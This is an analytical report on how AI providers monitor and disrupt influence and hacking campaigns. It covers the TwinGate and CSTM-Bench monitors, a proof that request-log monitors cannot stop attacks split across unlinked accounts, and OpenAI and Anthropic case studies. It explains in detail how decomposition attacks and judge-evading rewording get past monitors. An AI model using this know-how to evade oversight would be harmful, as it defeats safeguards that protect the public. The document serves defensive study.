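A monitor that clusters requests by meaning works best when the parts of a campaign are similar. Like Clio, it could put the manager's five dissimilar sessions in different clusters.

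In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model to group requests by purpose. They took more than 8,600 harmful goals from general collections used in safety tests and had AI models break each goal into harmless-looking requests. Training moved requests that served the same harmful goal closer together, even if they concerned different subjects, and moved ordinary requests away from them.

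TwinGate compares each new request with all the earlier ones and blocks it if the trained model places it close enough to any of them. A second embedding model, without this training, looks for requests that closely repeat old ones. TwinGate gives these the same verdict as before, which protects popular harmless questions.

TwinGate blocked at least one request for about 77% of the goals that were not in its training data, and it wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The first block came on average at the second or third request. When Sun and colleagues required three matching earlier requests before blocking, instead of one, the share of goals with at least one blocked request fell to 51%.

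TwinGate uses no account data. It stores two vectors and a verdict for each request. A provider that kept only these records could refuse a request but wouldn't know whose account to investigate, and refusing one batch of comments does little to stop a campaign.

### Reading the full log or keeping a short memory

Once a provider has gathered related sessions, it might give them all to a capable model. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this with CSTM-Bench, a collection of invented scenarios about agents in jobs such as customer support, financial advice and software deployment. In one type of attack, a user has the agent read a settings file in one session, summarise it in another and send the summary outside the company in a third.

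The benchmark has two sets of 54 scenarios. Each set contains 26 attacks, 14 plainly harmless scenarios and 14 harmless ones that look suspicious, for example because a long series of routine approvals ends with one more request. To make the harder set, a second model reworded the sessions that a judge had flagged until the judge accepted them or the model ran out of attempts. The rewording kept details such as web addresses and file names.

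Azarafrooz compared three ways of using the same Claude model. The model either judged each session separately, read the whole log, or read a memory of up to 50 fragments that a program had selected because they stood out.

| Method | Attacks caught, easier set | Attacks caught, harder set | False alarms on confusing harmless scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
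| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Memory of 50 fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The session-by-session judge was bound to do worse on the harder set because the rewording was designed to get past it. The drop when the model read the full log is more informative, because the model had every message and the longest log filled less than 15% of the text it could accept at once. Azarafrooz concludes that the harmless material drowned out the signs of an attack. On the harder set, reading the full log caught 5 of the 12 attacks that the session judge missed, but missed 6 that the session judge caught.

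The short memory lost much less, but the evidence for this is thin. Detecting 19 of the 26 attacks is compatible with a true detection rate of about 54% to 86%, and detecting 13 with a rate of about 32% to 68%, so the ranges overlap. All the judging and rewording used Claude models with first-draft prompts. The model with the memory also received a different prompt from the one with the full log, which may explain some of the difference.

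The test also leaves out the hardest part of linking. Each scenario contains roughly twenty sessions that are already grouped, whereas a provider would first have to find them among millions.

### What a request log cannot show

These monitors all need something in the requests or accounts that points to a common purpose. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), which has the same lead author as TwinGate, examines how well any monitor could do if an attacker left no such trace.

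It distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group contains the requests that a provider can connect through accounts, timing, network data and similar evidence. An access coalition contains the requests whose answers reach the same party, who can combine them. If the manager's five accounts share no usable signal, they form five linkable groups but one access coalition. Two strangers who share a login form one linkable group but two access coalitions. A provider can observe the linkable groups, but parties combine the answers outside its service.

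Suppose a hacking task needs three pieces of code, and three accounts with no visible connection each request one. An attacker might control all three accounts and assemble the pieces, or three unrelated programmers might each need one piece for their own work. The provider's log would contain the same requests, accounts and times in either case.

A monitor that sees only this log must therefore make the same decisions in both worlds. If it allows all three requests, the attacker succeeds in the first world, but if it blocks any of them, it refuses an innocent programmer in the second. Sun and colleagues prove that this holds for any monitor limited to the log, even one with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each request is for.

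The limit also applies to anything a provider computes from the log. Vectors, clusters, summaries and draft answers would be the same in both worlds, so the provider can't use them to tell who combines the answers. A better model might identify more accurately what a piece of code can do, but it couldn't determine from the log where the code went.

In the terms of the earlier example about Chinese accounts, the proof covers a case in which every available signal has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't show that linking is generally impossible. A shared payment card or an unusual template has a higher ratio. The published cases can't show how often operators avoid leaving any such signal in practice.

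### The price of blocking without a link

A provider could still block some requests at random, though this would also block some requests from innocent users. Sun and colleagues calculate how much protection this would provide.

To stop a task, the provider has to block at least one part that the task needs. Suppose four harmless users request the same part as the attacker, and nothing distinguishes the five requests. If the provider wants a 50% chance of blocking the attacker's request, it has to block each of the other four with the same probability, so on average it will block two harmless requests.

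The number of harmless matches can differ from part to part. If a task needs three parts with 4, 10 and 20 matches, the provider should concentrate on the one with 4. Repeating this for every task gives the result:

attack success = max(0, 1 − B ÷ D)

B is the average number of matching harmless requests that the provider blocks during one campaign. D is the sum, over all tasks, of the number of harmless matches for the part of the task that has the fewest. "Attack success" is the attacker's chance of completing the least protected task when the provider uses the best possible strategy.

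Under that strategy, the provider chooses the cheapest part of every task in advance. At the start of a campaign, it makes one random choice to block either all requests for those parts, with probability B ÷ D, or none of them. A single choice for all the tasks works better than one for each, because separate choices would give the attacker more chances to complete at least one task.

The experiments use 91 hacking tasks that need 365 parts in total. In the simplest version, each part has one matching harmless request. There are then 365 harmless requests, and D is 91 because the cheapest part of each task has one match. If the provider blocks 1% of the harmless requests, B is 3.65 and attack success is:

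1 − 3.65 ÷ 91 ≈ 0.96

The attacker still succeeds about 96% of the time. To bring success down to zero, the provider would have to block 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or about 25%.

Sun and colleagues also collected 11,393 harmless requests that matched the same parts, with 10 to 53 for each part. To stop every attack, the provider would have to block 1,998 of these requests (D), or 17.54%. This share was lower than before because the provider could choose to block parts that few innocent users wanted.

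The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker plans all the requests in advance and makes one attempt at each part.
- The attacker can't complete a task in any other way.
- Each harmless request matches only one part of one task. If several tasks needed the same part, one block could disrupt them all and the provider would do better.
- Nothing visible to the provider makes the attacker's request look different from its harmless matches.

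The last assumption matters most. Suppose the harmless requests for each part keep coming from one familiar group of users, such as the staff of a software company, while the attacker's request comes from a new account. The provider can then block the first request from any unfamiliar group and allow the rest. For the same 11,393 requests, this stops every attack and wrongly blocks about 0.80%, or roughly one harmless request for each of the 91 tasks.

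| Harmless requests | Attack success if 1% are blocked | Share blocked to stop every attack |
|---|---|---|
| One match for each part | 96% | 24.93% |
| 11,393 matches, each user new to the provider | 94% | 17.54% |
| The same 11,393, from familiar recurring groups | 0% | About 0.80% |

Real customers would fall somewhere between the last two rows. When Sun and colleagues assigned the harmless requests to groups at random, the attacker's success at a 1% block rate was typically about 80%, with most results between 36% and 91%. For every version of this defence, at any fixed, low rate of wrongful blocks, the attacker's success approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows.

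The percentages also cover only harmless requests that match a part of an attack. If such requests made up 1% of a provider's harmless traffic, blocking a quarter of them would block 0.25% of that traffic. A provider might accept blocking that much to prevent serious attacks on hospitals.

### Why the practical results differ

Sun and colleagues also ran working monitors on some of the tasks. They allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. In the main test, the best monitor within both limits used a model to judge each request together with a running summary of related ones, and it let 97.64% of attacks through. Versions of TwinGate and of the clustering monitor blocked nothing at the settings that met the limits.

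The earlier tests, in which the monitors succeeded, used different harmless traffic. The clustering monitor had to find hacking exercises among ordinary programming and web conversations, and TwinGate had to find pieces of harmful goals among general questions, so recognising what a request was about helped a lot in both tests. In the August experiments, innocent users asked for exactly the same things as the attacker. A corrected version of TwinGate could still tell the relevant requests from unrelated traffic fairly well, with an accuracy of 0.78, but it did no better than chance at telling the attacker's requests from the innocent users' matching ones.

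The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clustering monitor, because the version in the August test used a very small judge with about two billion parameters. A stronger judge might have been better at recognising hacking-related requests, but according to the proof, it could not have identified who combined the answers.

Sun and colleagues compared two idealised monitors. The first had exact information about which part each request supplied and kept a single record for all users. To stop every attack, it had to block about 22% of the matching harmless requests. The second also had information about who would combine the answers, and it stopped every attack without blocking any harmless requests. Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need evidence or constraints from outside the request log, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for each new identity or limits on what users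 can do with the answers.

All of these experiments use invented hacking tasks. Public data doesn't show which real users combine their answers, so nobody can yet say how closely the experiments' assumptions match real traffic.

### What carries over to persuasion

The two-worlds argument applies well to the consumer group. Its twenty volunteers may ask for the same comments about electricity prices as the manager of the fake profiles, just as innocent programmers may ask for the same code as a hacker. If nothing else links the manager's accounts, analyzing the requests alone cannot distinguish him from the volunteers. Harmless matches would probably also make up a larger share of traffic than in hacking, because many people ask for short posts and comments. The rest of the comparison with hacking is inference.

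A persuasion campaign depends on volume, so blocking some of its requests reduces its output but may never stop it entirely. A campaign that wanted 1,000 comments and got 900 can still post those 900, whereas a hacker missing one of four pieces of code may have nothing that works.

Random blocking nevertheless offers a worse tradeoff against persuasion than against hacking. In the example with 365 parts, blocking 10% of the matching harmless requests would cut attack success from 100% to about 60%, because a task needs four parts on average and fails if any one is missing. In a comment campaign, each block removes only the comments in that request. If the provider can't tell the manager from the volunteers and blocks 10% of all such requests, the manager and the volunteers each lose 10% of their comments.

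A signal that singles out the campaign would work much better. A simple measure of this is the block rate for campaign requests divided by the block rate for harmless ones. When Sun and colleagues tried many thresholds for their monitors on unfamiliar types of task, the median ratio was 1.03, hardly better than random blocking. The hypothetical template rule in the example about marketers flagged 80% of the campaign accounts and 1% of the innocent ones, a ratio of 80. Those figures were invented, but they illustrate why a provider should look for shared templates and access data before it blocks requests by topic.

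Sending more requests also gives an operator more chances to reveal a link between accounts. Suppose each request has a 2% chance of exposing one, perhaps through a reused phrase or a login from the wrong connection. The chance of at least one slip is about 8% over 4 requests and about 87% over 100, the number of batches in the Bangladeshi operation. This calculation assumes slips are independent, which favors the provider, because a program will either avoid a given mistake in every batch or repeat it in every batch.

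The other important difference is that a hacker can keep the assembled code private, but comments must be published to influence people. If comments requested by five unconnected accounts appear on profiles that repost one another, the provider has evidence of pooling that its request log could not contain. If the volunteers had requested the same comments, the posts would have appeared under twenty real names. This evidence covers only public posts and comes too late to prevent the first ones, but the provider can close the accounts before a months-long campaign sends its later requests.

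The monitors would need changes to catch persuasion campaigns. The clustering monitor adds up suspicion scores, and a request for ten comments about electricity prices should get a very low score. Suppose the system adds the five highest scores in a cluster and flags it for a closer look when they total 2. Five moderately suspicious hacking requests scoring 0.5 each would reach 2.5. Five comment requests scoring 0.02 each would reach only 0.1, and a thousand more with the same score would not raise the total because only the top five count. A version for persuasion would have to score something other than harm, such as how rare a template is or whether the user has supplied an invented biography for the comment's author.

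The short memory in CSTM-Bench has a similar weakness, because it keeps the fragments that stand out, and a tired nurse's complaint about her power bill is designed not to stand out. The memory might keep the manager's table of forty invented people but discard the comments written in their names.

TwinGate's approach seems more promising for the manager's five dissimilar sessions, since it could learn that tables of personas, batches of comments and posting calendars often belong together. But TwinGate was trained on thousands of harmful goals, whereas OpenAI's public reports had covered only a few dozen networks by October 2025. A provider could use AI models to generate thousands of practice campaigns, as TwinGate's developers did for their split-up requests, but a monitor trained on these might learn patterns typical of the models rather than of real operators. It would also have to learn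 that a novelist, a marketing agency and a political party's press office request the same combination of tasks.

Providers have more time to respond to persuasion campaigns than to hacking. A hacking monitor has to act within seconds because a single answer may complete an attack. One more batch of comments usually does little harm, so a provider could let the model answer and have people review the most suspicious clusters afterwards. An automatic system with the 1.5–3% false refusal rates found in tests of the clustering monitor would interrupt 15,000 to 30,000 of every million harmless conversations, which would be hard to defend for political writing.

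## Operators who use several AI companies or run their own models

Even a monitor that pools requests across accounts covers only one company's customers. The manager of the hundred fake profiles could invent his personas with ChatGPT, write the comments with Claude and translate them with a model on his own computer. OpenAI and Anthropic would each see part of the work, and no AI company would have a record of the translations.

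In late 2025 OpenAI came across an operation that seems to have done most of its work where the company couldn't see it. OpenAI learned how large the operation was because one participant used ChatGPT for paperwork.

### A refusal, then a status report

In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, and she became Japan's prime minister later that month. According to OpenAI, the user's plan had six parts:

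- post and amplify negative comments about her
- criticise her stance on immigration, partly by emailing complaints to politicians from supposed foreign residents
- use fake accounts and local internet users to complain about the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- stir up anger about American tariffs
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report followed the plan closely but left out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

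Investigators searched for that hashtag and found a small number of posts using it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, starting in late October. The posts included memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farmers. In November other accounts posted the same memes with a slightly different hashtag that meant the same thing in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel used both hashtags for the same video, so the operators had probably corrected their wording. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

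The hashtag is good evidence that the status report described a real campaign, since few people would independently invent the same awkward Japanese phrase. It is weaker evidence that any particular account took part, because anyone can copy a hashtag. Many of the accounts were created in late October, which strengthens the link a little.

Hardly anyone saw the posts. The YouTube videos had four views at most, posts on X and Pixiv typically got no reaction, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably found only part of the campaign, because the user said the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's social media accounts in the first few days.

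### What one account revealed

The user called the wider programme "cyber special operations". One draft report claimed that 300 operators worked on it in the user's province, and other drafts mentioned similar teams elsewhere in China. OpenAI concluded that the programme had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user listed more than 100 tactics, such as filing thousands of abuse reports against a critic's account and spreading a false obituary of a living dissident.

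The user also wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models that anyone can download, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. The reports described AI systems, mostly run on the teams' own machines, that monitored and profiled people, translated text and wrote content. OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used these models.

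The account also helped OpenAI connect the programme to older campaigns. In one prompt the user wrote about a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents. The same phrase is the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024. OpenAI also found an X account that had posted the Takaichi hashtag in November and, ten months earlier, had insulted Li Ying, a dissident named as a target in the user's reports.

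OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) notes that the "Data Center Bandwagon" users also attacked Li. Sharing a target is a much weaker connection than the website's unusual name, because Li is one of the best-known critics of the Chinese government online and unrelated pro-government operators are likely to attack him too.

OpenAI could not see much of the programme, including what the teams asked DeepSeek or Qwen to write. Only the social networks could check whether the operators had really sent thousands of false abuse reports, and no internet search could show whether officers had put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

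The user's figures on success are more believable than most because they are unflattering, and someone reporting to a superior has little reason to understate success. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

### "Dark Clark" and its internal reports

In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian operation in Latin America it called "Dark Clark". The users mostly had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors, and fake material was a minority of the work, according to the NPR story *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, carried by KIOS.

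One report described a hoax in Peru. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one of the events. After a Polish news story about the event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. CNA reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the first of its cases to receive that rating.

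The operators also ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented manager called Mia Clark. Lautman writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the center published more than 60 articles. Many contained original research by people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. A search for ChatGPT's outputs would have missed anything these researchers wrote themselves.

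The internal reports discussed salaries, hiring and dismissals, according to *OpenAI*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. OpenAI inferred from this that the users probably controlled the centre and weren't merely working for it or watching it. The inference seems sound, because an outside observer could describe the centre's articles but would have no reason to discuss whom it should fire.

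Other reports were less reliable. CNA notes that the operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents for which they could take credit, whether or not they had been involved. Such claims make it harder to link campaigns as well as to measure their success. The operators claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti in Buenos Aires. Investigators had previously linked both to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the Wagner Group. The operators also asked ChatGPT about Politology repeatedly. But rivals, former colleagues or employees padding their reports might do the same, and Lautman writes that OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both operations.

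One way to test such a claim is to compare the report with what was public when the user wrote it. Anyone can claim responsibility for graffiti that the press has already covered. A photograph that a Peruvian school had sent only to the fake education authority would be much better evidence, because an outsider couldn't have found it in the news.

### One user with ChatGPT and Gemini

The person behind the "No Bell" articles about African politics combined the services of two AI companies. The operation is named after an article that proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize in order to annoy Donald Trump's team.

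The user sometimes asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. Once, the user uploaded an image that Gemini had apparently made and asked ChatGPT to change it. The image later became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya.

OpenAI could therefore see that the user was probably also a Google customer, but not what else the user had asked Gemini to do. Google would have seen a request for a banner about Kenya, but not the articles or the instructions in Russian that the ChatGPT user attributed to a manager, and without those the request looks harmless. Meta could see a third part of the operation, because its transparency settings showed that some of the supposedly African news pages had administrators in Russia and Ukraine, and that one of them, "Kenya Watchtower", had previously been called "Farmtown5".

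It would have been useful for OpenAI to send Google the image. If Google still had the original, it could have looked up the account that requested it, much as a provider looks up the author of a published tweet. OpenAI doesn't say whether it sent the image.

An operator could avoid this leak by never moving material between the two services, but that is usually impractical because an article needs a picture and a video needs a script. Someone who writes the text with one model and makes the visuals with another will often mention the second tool in prompts to the first.

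### Tips and indicators

Companies can partly make up for what each one misses by exchanging indicators, which are traces such as domains, social media handles and distinctive texts. For the French advertising agency's 70 news sites, Anthropic published a sample of the domains, the X accounts paired with them and the identifier of their shared deployment, and made the full list available separately. In other cases it listed hosting addresses, code repositories and hashtags.

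The published cases show tips travelling in several directions.

| Case | Who sent the tip | What the sender passed on | What the recipient found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No Bell" | Meta to OpenAI | A lead, with no published details | A ChatGPT account that wrote articles and posts |
| Kenya | OpenAI to Anthropic | News of banned users who had returned to ChatGPT | A Claude account that wrote 50 tweets at a time |
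| Central African Republic | Outside researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic | Information from two invoices | A group of ChatGPT accounts and a Claude account |

In the Kenyan case, the tip was valuable because it showed Anthropic where to look. Without it, a single account writing tweets in batches of 50 would have been hard to distinguish from the many accounts that marketers use.

All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) draws on unusually good evidence in the Central African case: invoices from April and May 2026 for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, each costing a little over €20 a month. The billing address was a building of tourist apartments in central Madrid, but the researchers traced the two email addresses on the invoices to Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic.

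OpenAI used this information to find a group of ChatGPT accounts, some already inactive. Their users had mostly asked ChatGPT to translate and summarise press reviews about the country and to search public sources. All Eyes on Wagner points out that such tasks would not immediately trigger any safeguards.

The Claude account that Anthropic closed after the same researchers' tip revealed much more. Its Russian-speaking user, in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to prepare daily material for a local radio station and told it to insert pro-Russian and anti-French messages. The user also had Claude score staff members' articles, recommend whom to dismiss, and draft contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. Other work included forged government documents and regularly updated files on opposition politicians.

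Anthropic believes that the user was Politology's local media coordinator but doesn't name him. He may well be the person on the invoices, since the role and the country match. If so, the activity OpenAI saw could pass for the work of a press office, but Anthropic could see its purpose.

### What companies keep to themselves

The indicators in these reports mostly describe an operation's public side. Companies don't publish complete prompts or the registration details of the accounts they close. In the Central African case, the researchers gave OpenAI a customer's email addresses, and OpenAI replied with a short description of what the accounts had done.

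Under the GDPR, a company that shares personal data to prevent abuse should share only what that purpose requires. A list of fake news sites usually meets that test more easily than a customer's whole conversation history, which might include a medical question or someone else's private messages.

Passing on customers' identities can also harm the wrong person. One of the ChatGPT invoices was in the name of a man who had worked at the French embassy in Bangui. Media outlets affiliated with Politology had been running a smear campaign against him since March. A company that sent the billing name to its competitors would have reported one of the operation's victims as the person running it.

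Companies could compare some identifiers without handing over their customer lists. Suppose OpenAI has banned an operator who used 29 phone numbers and wants to know whether any of them are registered with Anthropic. Sharing hashes of the numbers would be risky, because someone could recover them by hashing all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers. A cryptographic method called private set intersection is safer, because it lets the companies find the numbers they have in common while revealing nothing about the others. They should start from confirmed operators, since millions of innocent people use both services.

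Antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors, including some agreements not to serve a customer. Sharing a tip that the recipient checks for itself should carry little legal risk. A common blacklist that closed an account at every company would carry more, and it would also spread one company's mistakes. The innocent marketers in the earlier example, who merely used the same scheduling tool, could lose access to every major model at once.

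In February 2026, American regulators asked for comments on collaboration between businesses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by calling for clear "safe harbors" for companies that work together on AI safety and cybersecurity. A safe harbor describes conduct that regulators promise not to challenge. The think tank's request suggests that companies are unsure what they may do, and that uncertainty alone can make their lawyers cautious.

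Competition discourages AI companies from sharing information about operations, even where it's legal. A company that explains how it recognised an operation reveals something about its detection systems to a rival, and asking for help means admitting that it may have missed something. Still, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic, one of its closest competitors.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share safety information, but its published scope does not include influence operations.

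Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three categories of information that members may exchange:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, hacking or autonomous action by a model

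An influence operator's new jailbreak would fit the agreement's first category, and an operator who bought access through a network of fraudulent accounts might fit the second. But a request for ten comments about electricity prices needs no jailbreak and can come from a paying customer, so the agreement doesn't obviously cover the most typical case.

The forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow, arguing that well-defined categories bring together the teams who work on the same problem and keep everyone from receiving too much irrelevant information. It also warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include profiling threat actors and improving systems that detect misuse.

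Members of the Frontier Model Forum have so far exchanged information such as security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the forum's *Progress Update*. The forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies too. Its six members in May 2026 did not include the developers of DeepSeek and Qwen, or the social networks X and TikTok, which would have to act on many indicators of an influence operation.

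A fourth category could cover influence operations, but these are harder to judge than jailbreaks. Companies can test whether a jailbreak works, but they need evidence about real people and their opinions to decide whether a group of political accounts is deceptive. Direct tips between investigators, like those in the table, may suit such cases better because the recipient can ask questions and make its own decision.

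### Models on the operator's own machines

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that make it work, can be downloaded by anyone. If an operator runs the model on a private computer, the developer receives no prompts, login times or payment details. Of the five kinds of signal that providers use to link accounts and sessions, only evidence from outside the service, such as published posts, is left.

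Investigators also can't look those posts up in a provider's record of what its model wrote, which would be the best way to use them. They can only compare the posts with one another, which worked poorly on the quiet campaigns in the Telegram tests.

Many customers use open-weight models through hosting companies instead of running them privately, and these companies have accounts and may keep logs like any other provider. So an investigator who recognises the style of an open-weight model in a post still doesn't know whether a provider has a record of it. Leaked documents or a seized server would be far better evidence of a privately run model than the wording of posts.

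The evidence in the Chinese case falls short of that. The claim about DeepSeek and Qwen comes from a participant who was writing for a superior. On Pixiv, one account that used the Takaichi hashtag had posted five cartoons, four of them labelled as AI-generated, and none seemed to come from OpenAI's models. The labels support the claim that the campaign had other AI tools, but they don't show which tools or where they ran. OpenAI had earlier reported on users from China who wanted open-weight models for monitoring social media and writing phishing emails, which makes the claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

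A private model protects a large organisation only if everybody uses it. If each of the 300 operators in the user's province has a 1% chance of doing some paperwork in a foreign chatbot, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). For a team of five, it is about 5%. A strict order against foreign chatbots would lower the risk for all 300 at once, and the provider would still have to notice the account. But a state programme with its own models may be easier to discover than a small agency with one, because it has more operators who might use a foreign chatbot.

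### Does monitoring only move operators elsewhere?

Sceptics can argue that refusing requests and closing accounts merely sends operators to another company or a private model. The Takaichi campaign supports this argument. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign in mid-October, but within about two weeks the user was reporting on its progress, so the refusal may not have delayed it at all.

In the Kenyan case, the operator may have moved to Claude after a ban from ChatGPT, or may have used both from the start. Anthropic gives no dates that would show which. Operators don't always turn to a second company because the first banned them. "No Bell" used Gemini for images while its ChatGPT account was still open.

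Closing accounts has sometimes delayed an operator. The earlier ban on an API-based network of fake commenters took it offline for about ten weeks, which would have removed roughly 19% of a year's output if the network had otherwise posted at a steady rate. An operator with a second model ready might lose only a day. Providers could measure the effect of bans more often by counting an operation's public posts in the months before and after a ban, although they would first have to recognise the operation when it returned.

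Losing a good model might also lower the quality of the work. The Takaichi campaign began with an unidiomatic hashtag that ChatGPT might have corrected, but the operators soon fixed it themselves. An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported together with "Dark Clark" is a better example of what AI can add. It used ChatGPT to refine and pitch articles under seven invented bylines and placed almost 100 of them in about a dozen outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that such an operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. But his point is about access to AI in general, and how much a ban hurts the work depends on how much worse the operator's next model is.

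Monitoring is easier to justify as a source of intelligence, because OpenAI's discoveries had consequences outside its own service. For example, KIOS reports that the Middle East Monitor removed the author pages of four invented journalists who had published at least 21 articles there. OpenAI also passed information about both the Russian and the Iranian operation to the authorities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

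Some operators have also been slow to learn from published cases. In June 2025 OpenAI described "Sneer Review", a Chinese operation whose members had used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their own work. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), another NPR story, reports that the procedures in the review closely matched the network's behaviour on social media. Sixteen months later OpenAI was still catching operators through their internal reports. These cases don't show that most operators are careless, because OpenAI would no longer find the ones who stopped using ChatGPT for paperwork.

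Gathering intelligence can also conflict with preventing harm. If OpenAI had closed the Chinese user's account immediately after the refusal in mid-October, it would not have received the status report and might never have found the hashtag. But each extra week the account stayed open, the user got more help with reports on the harassment of dissidents. OpenAI doesn't say when it first noticed the account, so it may not have chosen to wait. A provider that does have the choice could leave an account open for a short, fixed period while it identifies the rest of the network, as long as the model keeps refusing the harmful requests.
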